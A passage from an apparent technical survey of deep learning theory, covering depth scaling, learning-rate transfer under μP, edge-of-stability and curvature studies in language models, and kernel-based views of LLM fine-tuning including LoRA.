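Here L is the number of blocks. Before training, the blocks' outputs are random and roughly independent, so without the factor L^(−α) their sum would grow like √L. Setting α = ½ keeps the sum at order 1. With α = 1, the random parts shrink to about 1/√L in total, and only the contributions that line up across blocks remain in the limit.

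The two exponents give different infinite-depth limits. According to Simon and colleagues, the state changes smoothly from block to block with a factor of 1/L, and moves like a random walk with a factor of 1/√L. They cite Dey and colleagues (2025), who found that transformers converge to qualitatively different solutions in the two limits.

The factor also determines how much each block has to learn. If L blocks together change the final state by order 1, each contributes about 1/L. The output of F then has to change by order 1 if the factor is 1/L, but only by about 1/√L if the factor is 1/√L, which is 0.125 for 64 blocks. In the second case, the change goes to zero as the depth grows, and each block becomes linear in its own weights. The output factor has the same effect in a wide network, but here it happens separately within each block. The network as a whole can still change its features,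 because many small changes accumulate.

Shigida and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute about which factor lets learning rates transfer across depth. Yang and colleagues favored 1/√L because it allows more diverse features across blocks, but they found it defective when a block contains more than one layer of weights, as a transformer's blocks do. Dey and colleagues observed transfer with 1/L but not with 1/√L, and they blamed the linearization. Mlodozeniec and colleagues observed transfer with both. Another group needed 1/√L for a different normalized transformer, trained mostly with the Muon optimizer.

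Shigida and colleagues chose 1/L and found that learning rates transferred and deep models trained stably. As they read the literature, nobody disputes that transfer works with 1/L, though it may make features less diverse. Simon and colleagues think it is still unclear which of the two limits matters more.

### Why transfer works at ordinary widths

A theorem about infinite width can show that the best learning rate stops changing once a network is wide enough, but not how wide that is. Such theorems also usually hold the dataset fixed as width grows, although a real network's width is far smaller than the size of its dataset. Simon and colleagues accept that the asymptotic theory doesn't fully explain why transfer works so well in practice.

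Hayou gave the first formal proof of transfer across width. According to *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026), he showed that under μP, the best learning rate for deep linear networks trained by gradient descent on the full dataset converges as width grows. The same paper notes that this convergence must also be fast enough for transfer to be useful.

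Near the best learning rate, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from that rate. Suppose widening a network from n units lowers its loss by about 1/n. If the best rate at width n differs from the best rate for a much wider network by about 1/√n, using it on the wider network raises the loss by about 1/n, which is about as much as the extra width lowers it. If the two rates differ by only about 1/n, the loss rises by about 1/n², which for n = 1,000 is about a thousandth of the gain from widening.

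*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) proposes a reason why the best learning rate settles quickly as width grows. It splits the loss into a part that comes from a few leading components of the network's training and a remainder from all the others. It conjectures that the leading part depends on the learning rate in nearly the same way at every width, while the remainder depends on width but varies little with the learning rate. The leading part would then determine the best learning rate, so a narrow network would be enough to find it.

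Its experiments fit this conjecture. A learning rate tuned at width 128 was essentially optimal at larger widths. The curves for the leading part nearly coincided across widths, although the total losses differed considerably. A related explanation is that the sharpness of the loss, which limits how large the learning rate can be, stays nearly the same across widths under μP.

If the conjecture is right, a learning rate tuned on a small model can be correct for a large one even when the small model is much worse at the task. Successful transfer would then give little reason to expect the two models to have similar losses or to have learned similar things.

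Longer training remains a problem for the theory. In practice, wider networks are trained for more steps, which *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks* describes as a major challenge. It cites a proof that fast transfer still holds with longer training in a form of linear regression, which is far simpler than a transformer. The token rule that Shigida and colleagues use for language models is an empirical fit.

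### Letting width and data grow together

When width and the amount of data both go to infinity, the result can depend on which goes first, and it often depends on their ratio. In residual networks with a suitable parametrization, however, width and depth can go to infinity in either order without changing the result.

Random data shows why the ratio matters. Suppose someone measures N unrelated quantities, each with variance 1, on P examples and calculates their covariance matrix. If P goes to infinity while N stays fixed, every eigenvalue approaches 1. If P and N grow together with four examples per quantity, the eigenvalues remain spread between 0.25 and 2.25 however large the matrix becomes, and a theorist who took P to infinity first would miss this spread.

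Simon and colleagues expect that a theory of hyperparameter transfer will also need a limit in which model size and data grow together. Yang and Hu's theorem doesn't cover that case because it fixes the number of training steps.

### Testing the Discretization Hypothesis

The Discretization Hypothesis treats practical networks as approximations to infinite ones. According to Simon and colleagues, it implies that finite size typically makes performance worse but saves data, time, memory and computing power. They suggest that the hypothesis might extend to the learning rate, batch size and dataset size.

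The Word2Vec and Omniglot results fit the hypothesis, since the infinite network did best and finite networks approached it as they widened. Some of the kernel comparisons seem to contradict it. Vyas and colleagues found that networks in the NTK parametrization became less accurate at very large widths, so finite width helped. But networks in μP keep learning features as they widen, so the benefit may not require finite width.

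Large learning rates raise a similar question, because the networks that Vyas and colleagues trained lost much of their advantage over kernels when the learning rate was very small. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that, for gradient descent on the full dataset, continuous-time training with a penalty on the curvature of the loss closely follows the path of training with a large learning rate. If so, the advantage doesn't strictly require a large learning rate.

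These cases show why the hypothesis is hard to refute. If someone finds a benefit of finite size, a defender can always propose another penalty or parametrization that might give an infinite network the same benefit. A direct comparison with the infinite network would be more convincing, but for deep nonlinear networks, calculating the exact μP limit beyond a few training steps takes too much computation. Researchers can still train increasingly wide networks under μP, tuning the other settings at each width, and see whether performance ever starts to decline.

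## Curvature of the loss, from small networks to language models

The highest learning rate at which a network trains stably depends on the curvature of its loss. This curvature hardly changes during training in the kernel regime, but it changes a great deal in small image networks. In 2026, several groups looked for the same changes in language models. Researchers have tested few other findings about optimization in models so much larger than the original ones, and some of the small-network findings have held up better than others.

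### The stability threshold

Near a minimum, a smooth loss usually looks like a bowl. With one parameter x and the minimum at zero, the loss is ½λx², where λ is the curvature, and a gradient step with learning rate η moves x to

(1 − ηλ)x

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ < 2/η. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. If the curvature is 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x lands on the other side of the minimum but half as far away. If the curvature is 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, and after ten steps x is about 58 times as far from the minimum as at the start.

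With many parameters, the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, takes the place of λ. Each eigenvalue of H is the curvature along the corresponding eigenvector, and on a quadratic loss gradient descent acts along each eigenvector separately. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, therefore limits the learning rate. One steep direction is enough to make training diverge, even if the loss is nearly flat in all the others.

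### Constant curvature in the kernel regime

For the squared error ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², the Hessian has two parts:

H = Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇²f(xᵢ)

The first sum has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel table Θ on the training set. The second sum is zero if the output is linear in the parameters, and small if the network is in the kernel regime. The sharpness is then the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, and it stays at its initial value during training.

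In the earlier example of two training points with a similarity of 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is 1.5. With any learning rate below 2/1.5, or about 1.33, the loss falls at every step, and with any larger one it eventually grows without limit. In a linear model, the loss never rises for a while and then recovers.

This prediction is for squared error. Under cross-entropy, the curvature also depends on how confident the network's predictions are, so the sharpness can change even if the kernel doesn't.

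### The jump to flatter regions

Real networks can recover from a learning rate that is too large, which Lewkowycz and colleagues (2020) called the catapult mechanism. As Kalra and colleagues summarize that work, when the learning rate exceeds about 2 divided by the sharpness, the loss first rises as training leaves its local basin. Training then converges in a flatter region where the same learning rate is stable.

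A network with two parameters is enough to show it. Let the output be ab, the target 0 and the loss ½(ab)². The kernel is a² + b², which equals the sharpness wherever the output is exactly zero. A gradient step changes the output f and the kernel λ as follows:

f → f(1 − ηλ + η²f²)

λ → λ − ηf²(4 − ηλ)

Take η = 1, so the threshold is 2, and start with an output of 0.1 and a kernel of 2.5. The output flips sign at each step, and its magnitude grows to 0.42 after five steps. The kernel falls slowly at first and then faster, because its change is proportional to the square of the output. By the fifth step it is 1.95, just under the threshold. The output then shrinks to 0.05 by the eighth step, and the kernel settles at about 1.26. If the kernel had started above 4/η, it would have risen instead, and training would have diverged.

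Wider networks take longer to recover. With n units in the NTK parametrization, the change in λ is divided by n, so the output has to grow to roughly √n before the kernel changes much. For 10,000 units, √n is 100. An output that starts at 0.1 and grows by half at each step takes about 17 steps to reach that size. The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the width, and an infinitely wide network never recovers.

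### Rising sharpness and the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 by gradient descent on the full dataset. The sharpness rose to about 2/η, the stability threshold, and then oscillated around that value for much of the remaining training. They called the rise progressive sharpening and the later stage the edge of stability. At the edge of stability, the loss increases at some steps but still falls over longer periods. Lowering the learning rate raises the threshold, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

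Kalra and colleagues reproduced this with a four-layer network of width 512. Their learning rate of 0.03 puts the threshold at about 67. Simon and colleagues include the edge of stability in their list of simple empirical laws of deep learning.

With squared error, progressive sharpening is evidence that a network is outside the kernel regime, because a constant kernel would keep the sharpness nearly constant.

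### Why training at the edge doesn't diverge

Gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges when the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) used the third derivative of the loss to explain why this doesn't happen in networks. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) set out this argument in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* and extend it to training with small batches.

A simple example is a valley whose walls get steeper along its length. The loss is ½S(z)x², where x is the position across the valley, z is the position along it, and S(z) is the curvature across the valley at z. The slope of the loss along the valley is ½S′(z)x², which hardly matters if x stays near zero. If the parameters bounce from wall to wall, x² is large, and gradient descent moves along the valley toward lower curvature. A quadratic approximation leaves out S′(z) because it is a third derivative of the loss,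 taken twice in x and once in z.

In a network, let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. To a good approximation,

x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the sharpness responds to a move along its own gradient. When x is small, y rises at a rate set by α. Once y is positive, x grows, by 10% a step if η = 0.1 and y = 1. When x² exceeds 2α/β, y begins to fall, and once y is negative, x shrinks and the cycle repeats.

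Damian, Nichani and Lee proved that, for a limited number of steps, gradient descent oscillates around a path that lowers the loss while the sharpness stays at 2/η. The proof assumes that only one eigenvalue is at the threshold.

Training with small batches settles at a sharpness below 2/η. Noise in the gradient keeps pushing x away from zero, so the restoring force acts even when the sharpness is under the threshold. In equilibrium, Liao and colleagues find that the gap is about

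ηβσ²/(4α)

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. This variance is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size, so halving the batch should about double the gap. They report that the formula agrees with measurements on several small networks trained on CIFAR-10. Andreyev and Beneventano had already identified a related quantity, the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, and this does settle at 2/η in small-batch training.

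### Sharpness doesn't always rise

Progressive sharpening depends on the learning rate. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with ten variants of gradient descent that use different kinds of momentum. They used batches of 4,096 images and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to about 1. Momentum multiplies the effective learning rate, by a factor of ten at the common setting of 0.9. After correcting for this factor, the ten optimizers gave nearly identical curves over most of the range.

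At low learning rates, the sharpness fell below its initial value and the loss barely improved. At middle rates, the sharpness rose and the loss dropped quickly. The choice of optimizer mattered only at high rates, near the edge of stability, because the optimizer sets the exact threshold. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer all showed these three regimes, although the shape of the curve differed for each.

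The low and middle regimes are partly earlier and later stages of the same training path. Every run had 200,000 steps, so a run with a tiny learning rate covered only the beginning of training. When Lee and Lee plotted the runs against the learning rate times the number of steps, the curves for low rates overlapped almost perfectly. In runs that did sharpen, sharpness first fell to a minimum. Sharpness may therefore fall in a study that covers only the start of training but rise in a longer one.

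### Critical sharpness

Measuring the sharpness of a large model takes many multiplications by the Hessian. Kalra and colleagues avoid this by asking a simpler question, which is how large the next step can be before the loss goes up. They take the direction in which the optimizer is about to move and find the smallest learning rate η_c at which a step in that direction increases the loss. The critical sharpness is

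λ_c = 2/η_c

To find η_c, they double or halve a trial learning rate until η_c lies between two tested values, then repeatedly halve the interval. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss and requires no second derivatives.

Critical sharpness measures the curvature along the step, which can be much lower than the maximum curvature. On a quadratic loss with plain gradient descent, it equals an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along its eigenvector. If half of the squared length lies in a direction with curvature 100 and half in a flat direction, the critical sharpness is 50. A step with a learning rate of 0.03 would then lower the loss, even though 0.03 is above the stability threshold of 0.02 for the high-curvature direction.

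The two measures can therefore behave differently. In the small CIFAR-10 network with full-batch training, ordinary sharpness rose steadily, while critical sharpness stayed nearly flat and then jumped to the threshold. With smaller batches, both rose gradually from the start.

Adam complicates the threshold because it rescales each parameter's gradient. The relevant curvature is that of the Hessian after the same rescaling, which researchers call the preconditioned sharpness. For Adam with momentum β₁ and weight decay γ, Kalra and colleagues derive the threshold

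(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

With β₁ = 0.9, the last factor is 19, so Adam tolerates a preconditioned sharpness nearly 20 times as high as 2/η.

### What the measurements at 7 billion parameters show

Kalra and colleagues first trained transformers with about 100 million parameters on web text, using batches of about a million tokens. They could measure the preconditioned sharpness directly in these models, and found progressive sharpening and the edge of stability. With a constant learning rate, the sharpness rose to the threshold and oscillated around it. When the learning rate warmed up, held steady and then decayed, the sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the threshold during the steady phase and rose again during the decay. The critical sharpness behaved similarly but stayed somewhat below the threshold.

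They then measured critical sharpness in the published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. It fell quickly early in pretraining, then rose through the rest of pretraining and through mid-training, a shorter stage on more selective data. This is good evidence that sharpness rises in a model with 7 billion parameters.

The sharpness measurements by Kalra and colleagues aren't evidence that OLMo-2 trained at the edge of stability, although they write in their abstract that they demonstrate both phenomena at scale. Establishing that would require comparing the sharpness with the threshold that applied during training. They measured with batches about 60 times smaller than the original ones, which they acknowledge changes the threshold. They also lacked the original optimizer states, so they rebuilt Adam's running averages over 100 steps with the parameters held fixed.

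The rise itself also doesn't imply that the model was at the edge. OLMo-2's cosine schedule had lowered the learning rate to about a fifth of its peak by the end of pretraining, which raised the threshold roughly fivefold. The sharpness could have risen with the threshold or more slowly. Part of the rise may also come from the optimizer, because critical sharpness depends on how Adam scales its steps as well as on the loss.

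The same paper applies the method to forgetting during fine-tuning. It computes a step on one mixture of data and finds the learning rate at which that step begins to increase the loss on another. When the fine-tuning mixture was mostly mathematics, the pretraining loss was about ten times as sensitive as the loss on other tasks. With about 70% pretraining data in the mixture, the sensitivities were about equal, so no single task limited the learning rate.

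Kalra and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model for a billion tokens at different mixtures and learning rates. A mixture with 60% pretraining data gave the best balance between scores on a mathematics test and a general-knowledge test. Training that increased the pretraining loss gave the best mathematics scores but hurt general knowledge. A curvature measurement on a large model, which took little compute, came close to predicting the result of a compute-intensive experiment, although the comparison covers only one model and one pair of tests.

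### Testing the quadratic model directly

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from real training runs. For each checkpoint, they replaced the loss of each batch with its quadratic approximation at that point and simulated further training on the approximation. If the simulation diverges while the real run continues normally, the quadratic approximation has failed. They tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, using language models of four sizes, from 43 million to 787 million parameters.

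The Hessian had negative eigenvalues throughout pretraining, and the quadratic approximation always failed along the corresponding directions. Along such a direction, the quadratic loss falls away on both sides of a maximum, and each step multiplies the distance from that maximum by 1 + η|λ|. With a learning rate of η = 0.01 and an eigenvalue of λ = −5, the distance grows by 5% a step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps. Halving the learning rate only doubles the number of steps this takes. Real training remained stable at the same points, so the true loss must curve back upward in a way that its second derivatives at the checkpoint don't capture.

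After warmup, the most negative eigenvalue was less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Cai and colleagues call this the edge of convexity, because the loss is almost convex. Earlier work had reported small negative eigenvalues in image networks. The Hessian of a single batch has, on average, a more negative lowest eigenvalue than the Hessian of the whole dataset, so Cai and colleagues measured the language model's negative eigenvalues with a method that draws new batches as it runs.

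To remove this effect before looking for the edge of stability, they added a bowl-shaped term to the quadratic loss, just steep enough to cancel the negative curvature. They then ran the simulation at a range of learning rates with the same sequence of batches. The critical learning rate is the smallest one at which the simulated parameters moved very far away. Training is at the edge of stability if the critical rate is close to the rate in use. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. For full-batch gradient descent, this definition reduces to the original one of Cohen and colleagues.

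By this test, the edge of stability was common at all four model sizes but not universal, and it depended heavily on batch size. In the smallest model, training stayed at the edge for much of the run with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences, and for less of the run with batches of 256. With smaller batches, after the early phase, the simulation was stable at every learning rate they tried. Each sequence had 1,024 tokens, so a batch of 1,024 sequences had about a million tokens, the batch size at which Kalra and colleagues found the edge in their own models.

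The batch size at which the edge appears also varied across five training datasets. It was larger for datasets with a larger critical batch size, which here means the largest batch that still gives a final loss within 0.3% of the best. Both batch sizes were largest for FineWeb (general web text) and smallest for OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages).

Training also left the edge when the learning rate dropped. After a moderate drop, the critical rate sometimes fell back to the new learning rate as the sharpness rose, but after a large drop it stayed well above the learning rate for the rest of the run. Developers usually decay the learning rate at the end of training, so a model can spend most of its training at the edge and still finish away from it.

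Learning rates that were much too high took training beyond the edge. At a peak rate of 0.04, the critical rate was about a tenth of the rate in use, and the final loss was worse. The third-derivative mechanism doesn't obviously explain why training doesn't diverge that far past the threshold, since it describes small oscillations close to it.

### How the landscape changes during pretraining

In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained models with 93 million to 530 million parameters. They found that sharpness was very low at initialization, shot up after the first update, and then fell steeply early in training. They describe this fall as contrary to progressive sharpening.

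The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they emphasize different parts of training. The critical sharpness of OLMo-2 fell quickly at first and rose only later, and Lee and Lee's small networks followed the same order.

The early fall gives a reason to warm up the learning rate. When Zhou and colleagues cut warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled near the end of warmup, and higher learning rates gave bigger spikes. The same happened with Muon, a newer optimizer, so the cause is not a quirk of AdamW at startup. The best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak learning rate over an eightfold range, but stayed at 1,024 steps when the peak doubled again.

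One weakness is that their stability condition involves the sharpness after the optimizer's rescaling, while their curves are for the unscaled Hessian. The two can change differently with AdamW.

Later in training, batch size mattered most. Zhou and colleagues compared batches from about 0.5 million to 7.8 million tokens and plotted the loss along a random direction through the final parameters. Small batches led to wider basins, and large ones led to deeper basins with lower loss.

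Their theory treats late training as a noisy process that can settle in any of several basins. It prefers the basin with the lowest value of

L + (τ/2) log det H

where L is the loss at the bottom, log det H is larger for narrower basins, and the noise scale τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose basin A has a loss of 2.50 and basin B has 2.51, and log det H is 20 higher for A. The extra penalty for A is 10τ. At τ = 0.0005 it is 0.005, which is less than A's advantage in loss, so training prefers the deeper basin A. At τ = 0.002 the penalty is 0.02, and training prefers the wider basin B.

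If only the noise scale matters, dividing the learning rate by 16 should have the same effect as multiplying the batch size by 16, or as dividing the learning rate by four and multiplying the batch size by four. In one experiment, these three schedules gave nearly identical loss curves, while only dividing the learning rate by four gave a different curve. The theory also suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them late in training. A run that increased its batch size in stages to 7.8 million tokens used about a quarter of the data to reach almost the same loss as a run that used 7.8 million throughout.

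These results support the practical rule more than the details of the theory. The derivation assumes infinitesimal steps, which rules out the edge of stability. It also assumes a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues, which Cai and colleagues did not find in their language models, and training long enough to select among basins.

A basin can look wider in these plots even when the sharpness is higher. The average curvature along random directions is proportional to the sum of all the eigenvalues, and the largest one contributes very little to that sum. Suppose the eigenvalues add up to 10,000 and the largest is 20. If the largest doubles to 40 while the rest fall by a tenth, the sharpness doubles but the sum drops to about 9,000, so the plot along a random direction looks flatter.

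### Equal sharpness across widths

Noci and colleagues reported in 2024 that under μP, the parametrization that preserves feature learning as networks widen, networks of different widths have nearly the same sharpness during training. Under the NTK parametrization, the way sharpness changes during training depends on width. This fits the theory, because wider networks there stay closer to the kernel regime, where sharpness cannot rise.

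Part of the agreement in sharpness across widths under μP follows from the edge of stability. If networks of every width train with the same base learning rate and all reach the edge, their sharpness must be about 2/η. It is more informative that they sharpen at a similar rate before reaching it. Equal sharpness may help explain why the learning rate transfers, but the learning rate can also transfer for other reasons, so successful transfer doesn't establish that a large model's sharpness matched the small one's.

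### Straight lines between trained networks

Another property of the loss, linear connectivity between trained networks, did not carry over from the smallest experiments. Frankle and colleagues (2020) trained two copies of a network from the same initial weights, on the same data in different random orders. They then measured the error at points on the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the error doesn't rise along this line, the two networks are linearly connected, which suggests that both runs ended in the same basin.

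For LeNet on MNIST, the two runs were linearly connected even when they separated at initialization. For larger networks on harder image tasks, the error rose sharply between the two runs unless they had shared the early part of training. The random order of the data therefore determines which basin a larger network enters, but only early in training.

In the kernel regime, every network would give the LeNet result. When the output is linear in the parameters and the loss is convex in the output, the loss on a line between two points never exceeds its higher endpoint value. The barrier between the larger networks is therefore further evidence that they leave the kernel regime early in training.

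Someone who had tested only LeNet could have concluded that the order of the data doesn't matter. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because this LeNet was a fully connected network with about 270,000 parameters, roughly as many as ResNet-20, one of the networks whose copies had to share some training first. The number of layers and the difficulty of the task also changed, and either could be responsible.

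### Flatness and generalization

Many researchers have hoped that curvature would also predict how well a network does on new data. The idea, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber set out in 1997, is that the loss on new data has a slightly different minimum from the training loss. If the two minima are 0.1 apart along some direction, a curvature of 2 adds only 0.01 to the loss on new data, while a curvature of 200 adds 1.

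The evidence on whether flatter solutions generalize better is mixed. Kalra and colleagues cite work by Kaur, Cohen and Lipton that questioned the link, and they summarize the experiments as showing better generalization in some settings and worse in others. They also note that networks with a flatter loss at initialization typically perform better, but this finding concerns how easily a network trains.

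Another problem with sharpness as an explanation is that it can change while the function stays the same. In the network with output ab, the pairs a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both multiply the input by 1, so they make identical predictions. If the target is also 1, the sharpness is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The same kind of rescaling between layers of a ReLU network also leaves its function unchanged. Anyone who claims that flat solutions generalize better must therefore specify which of these equivalent settings they mean, or rely on the fact that a given training method tends to find only some of them.

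In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the largest batches gave the narrowest basins and the lowest loss on held-out text. But all the runs took the same number of steps, so the run with the largest batches used about 160 billion tokens and the run with the smallest used about 10 billion. The extra data alone could explain the lower loss, so the result is not a clear counterexample.

The question also matters less for language models that see most of their text only once. Each new batch is effectively test data, so the training loss is close to the loss on new text. Reaching a low loss matters more than choosing among solutions that fit the training set equally well. That choice was the original puzzle in image classification.

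### From these models to frontier systems

These studies tested for the edge of stability in models of up to 787 million parameters and tracked rising sharpness in models of up to 7 billion. Cai and colleagues found the edge at every size they tested, over an 18-fold range, and the third-derivative mechanism doesn't require a small model, so finding the edge in a much larger one would not be surprising. But whether a given model trains at the edge depends on its learning rate and batch size at each stage, which the developers of frontier models generally don't publish. Even public checkpoints and a published recipe didn't settle the question for OLMo-2, because the optimizer states were missing and full-sized batches required too much compute.

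Whether sharpness rises depends mainly on the learning rate schedule. Decaying the learning rate raises the stability threshold, which lets sharpness increase, and most large language models train with some form of decay. The claim that sharpness rises late in pretraining is therefore easier to extend to a frontier model than the claim that it has a particular value.

Negative curvature is the finding that depends least on training choices. Cai and colleagues found it at every batch size and learning rate they tried, so an analysis of a larger model that assumes a convex quadratic loss needs to justify that assumption separately. The size of the negative eigenvalues relative to the positive ones could still change with model size.

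The optimizer directly affects the threshold. Nearly all the language-model measurements used AdamW, and Cai and colleagues leave Muon to future work. Zhou and colleagues also saw the early fall in sharpness with the optimizers Adam-mini and Lion, which suggests that this fall is less sensitive to the choice of optimizer than the threshold is.

The batch size at which the edge appears differed between web text and mathematics, so any claim about batch size depends on the training data. A threshold measured on FineWeb may be wrong by an unknown factor for frontier models, because their developers don't disclose their data mixtures and change them during training.

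None of these studies measured curvature during reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own text and is rewarded for better answers. The pretraining loss is a fixed function of the parameters, apart from the choice of batch, but in reinforcement learning each update changes the text used for the next one. A Hessian computed on the current text therefore describes a loss that changes with the next update. Kalra and colleagues note that their relative measure could compare the pretraining loss with a reinforcement learning objective, which would at least indicate how large an update can be before the model begins to lose what it learned in pretraining.

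## The kernel approximation in large language models

Pretraining builds a language model's features from random weights, a process that a fixed kernel can't describe. Fine-tuning starts with those features and often needs only a small change in the model's outputs, so it may stay close to the kernel regime.

### Why a small change favors the kernel

A small initial error helps keep training lazy, because the parameters have less far to move. In the earlier one-parameter model with α = 1, reaching a target of 1 changed the slope by 41%, while reaching a target of 0.1 would change it by only 5%.

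The kernel is also better after pretraining, because the model's gradients then depend on what it has learned. At random initialization, the kernel reflects only the architecture and the randomly drawn weights. Yang and Hu's proof that pretraining is useless in the kernel limit doesn't apply here, because it assumes that pretraining was also lazy.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea on language. Wei and colleagues had already replaced the fine-tuning of image networks with regression on the pretrained network's kernel, and came within 6 percentage points of its accuracy on several tasks. Malladi and colleagues say that fine-tuning shows kernel behavior if it meets two conditions. Linearization means that each update changes the output by about as much as the gradient predicts:

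f(x; θ_t) − f(x; θ_{t−1}) ≈ ∇f(x; θ_{t−1})·(θ_t − θ_{t−1})

Fixed features means that the gradient stays close to its value before fine-tuning:

∇f(x; θ_t) ≈ ∇f(x; θ₀)

Very small steps satisfy linearization almost automatically, but the gradient can still drift a long way over many of them.

They prove that fine-tuning meets both conditions at infinite width if the pretrained model already solves the task in that limit. A prompt makes this assumption more plausible because it makes the task resemble pretraining. To classify a film review, for example, they add "It was ___." and compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. The usual alternative is to attach a new output layer. If that layer starts with random weights, its first predictions are poor however wide the pretrained model is, so the theorem doesn't apply.

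### A kernel for Adam

The NTK describes plain gradient descent, but developers usually fine-tune with Adam. Early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam's running averages cover gradients that are nearly the same. Only the sign of each parameter's gradient then matters. Malladi and colleagues derive the matching kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′))

Here x′ is the example in the update and x is the input whose output changes. This kernel isn't symmetric. If two examples have gradients (3, 1) and (1, −2), their NTK value is 1 in both directions. Under the sign kernel, an update that raises the second example's output also raises the first's (kernel value 2), but an update that raises the first's output lowers the second's (kernel value −1).

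Standard kernel regression needs a symmetric kernel, so they also tried a version that takes the signs of both gradients. The derivation covers only early training. They cite Littwin and Yang, who found that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

### Fourteen language tasks

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with over 100 million parameters that learned to fill in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They repeated each test on five random training sets. The table compares fine-tuning by SGD with regression on the pretrained model's NTK for six of the tasks. The scores are accuracies, except for MRPC, where they are F1 scores.

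| Task | Fine-tuned, 16 examples | Kernel, 16 examples | Fine-tuned, 64 examples | Kernel, 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review (SST-2) | 89.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 88.5 | 88.6 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Paraphrase or not (MRPC) | 73.9 | 73.4 | 82.8 | 79.2 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 62.1 | 60.1 | 72.8 | 67.3 |
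| Does one sentence imply the other? (SNLI) | 65.7 | 57.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 80.3 | 56.0 | 93.2 | 77.8 |

They counted a task as solved if the kernel reached 90% of the fine-tuned score, and the kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks. Different training processes can reach the same accuracy, so they also checked the two conditions for kernel behavior, and 8 tasks consistently met both.

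The thresholds for this check were set by hand and were generous. Linearization had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The average relative change in the kernel's entries had to stay below 2, so a kernel whose entries all doubled would have met this threshold. "Kernel behavior" in these experiments is therefore a much looser standard than the nearly constant kernel required by the infinite-width theorems.

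The kernel's performance depended heavily on using a prompt. On tasks where it trailed fine-tuning by only 3 points with a prompt, it trailed by up to 16 points with a new output layer instead.

### Where the approximation breaks

Five tasks consistently lacked kernel behavior: TREC, QNLI, the implication tasks SNLI and MNLI, and MPQA, which asks whether a short phrase is positive or negative. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. The TREC prompt was little more than a colon. The SNLI and MNLI prompts put "Maybe" between two sentences, which is ungrammatical. The MPQA prompt was designed for full sentences but followed phrases of one or two words. These explanations are plausible, but Malladi and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results.

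Initial accuracy doesn't explain the pattern. RoBERTa was well above chance on MNLI and SNLI before fine-tuning, yet the kernel did poorly. RoBERTa began near chance on QNLI and on RTE, which is also an implication task, yet the kernel came close to fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues call these tasks an unsolved puzzle.

A high learning rate can also take fine-tuning out of the kernel regime. The kernel solved AG News, a news classification task, but fine-tuning with Adam showed no kernel behavior there. Malladi and colleagues had chosen the learning rate for the best accuracy, and it was higher than the task required.

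More data widened the gap on five of the six sentence-pair tasks. On SNLI, it grew from 7.9 to 11.8 points when the training set became four times as large. Vyas and colleagues found the same tendency in image networks. In the language model experiments, however, scores varied by several points between training sets, and the gap shrank on TREC. Larger datasets also usually mean longer fine-tuning, and the sign kernel no longer approximates Adam in longer runs.

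All of this evidence comes from one model and small classification tasks. Malladi and colleagues argue that their theory also covers models that generate text, but they did not fine-tune any.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, saves memory by freezing each weight matrix W and training only a low-rank correction BA. One factor starts at random values and the other at zero. At the start, only the factor set to zero has a nonzero gradient, which is a random projection of the gradient for W. The kernel consists of dot products between gradients, and random projections approximately preserve dot products if they keep enough dimensions. Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA with a high enough rank therefore has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning with SGD, and they found similar accuracy on several tasks.

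The theorem explains LoRA's success only where full fine-tuning already shows kernel behavior. It also holds for fine-tuning with a new output layer, but the kernel approximates full fine-tuning poorly in that setting.

### How training on one answer changes others

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the empirical NTK without assuming that it stays constant. A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities π. After one small gradient step on an example x₁, the log-probabilities for another input x change by

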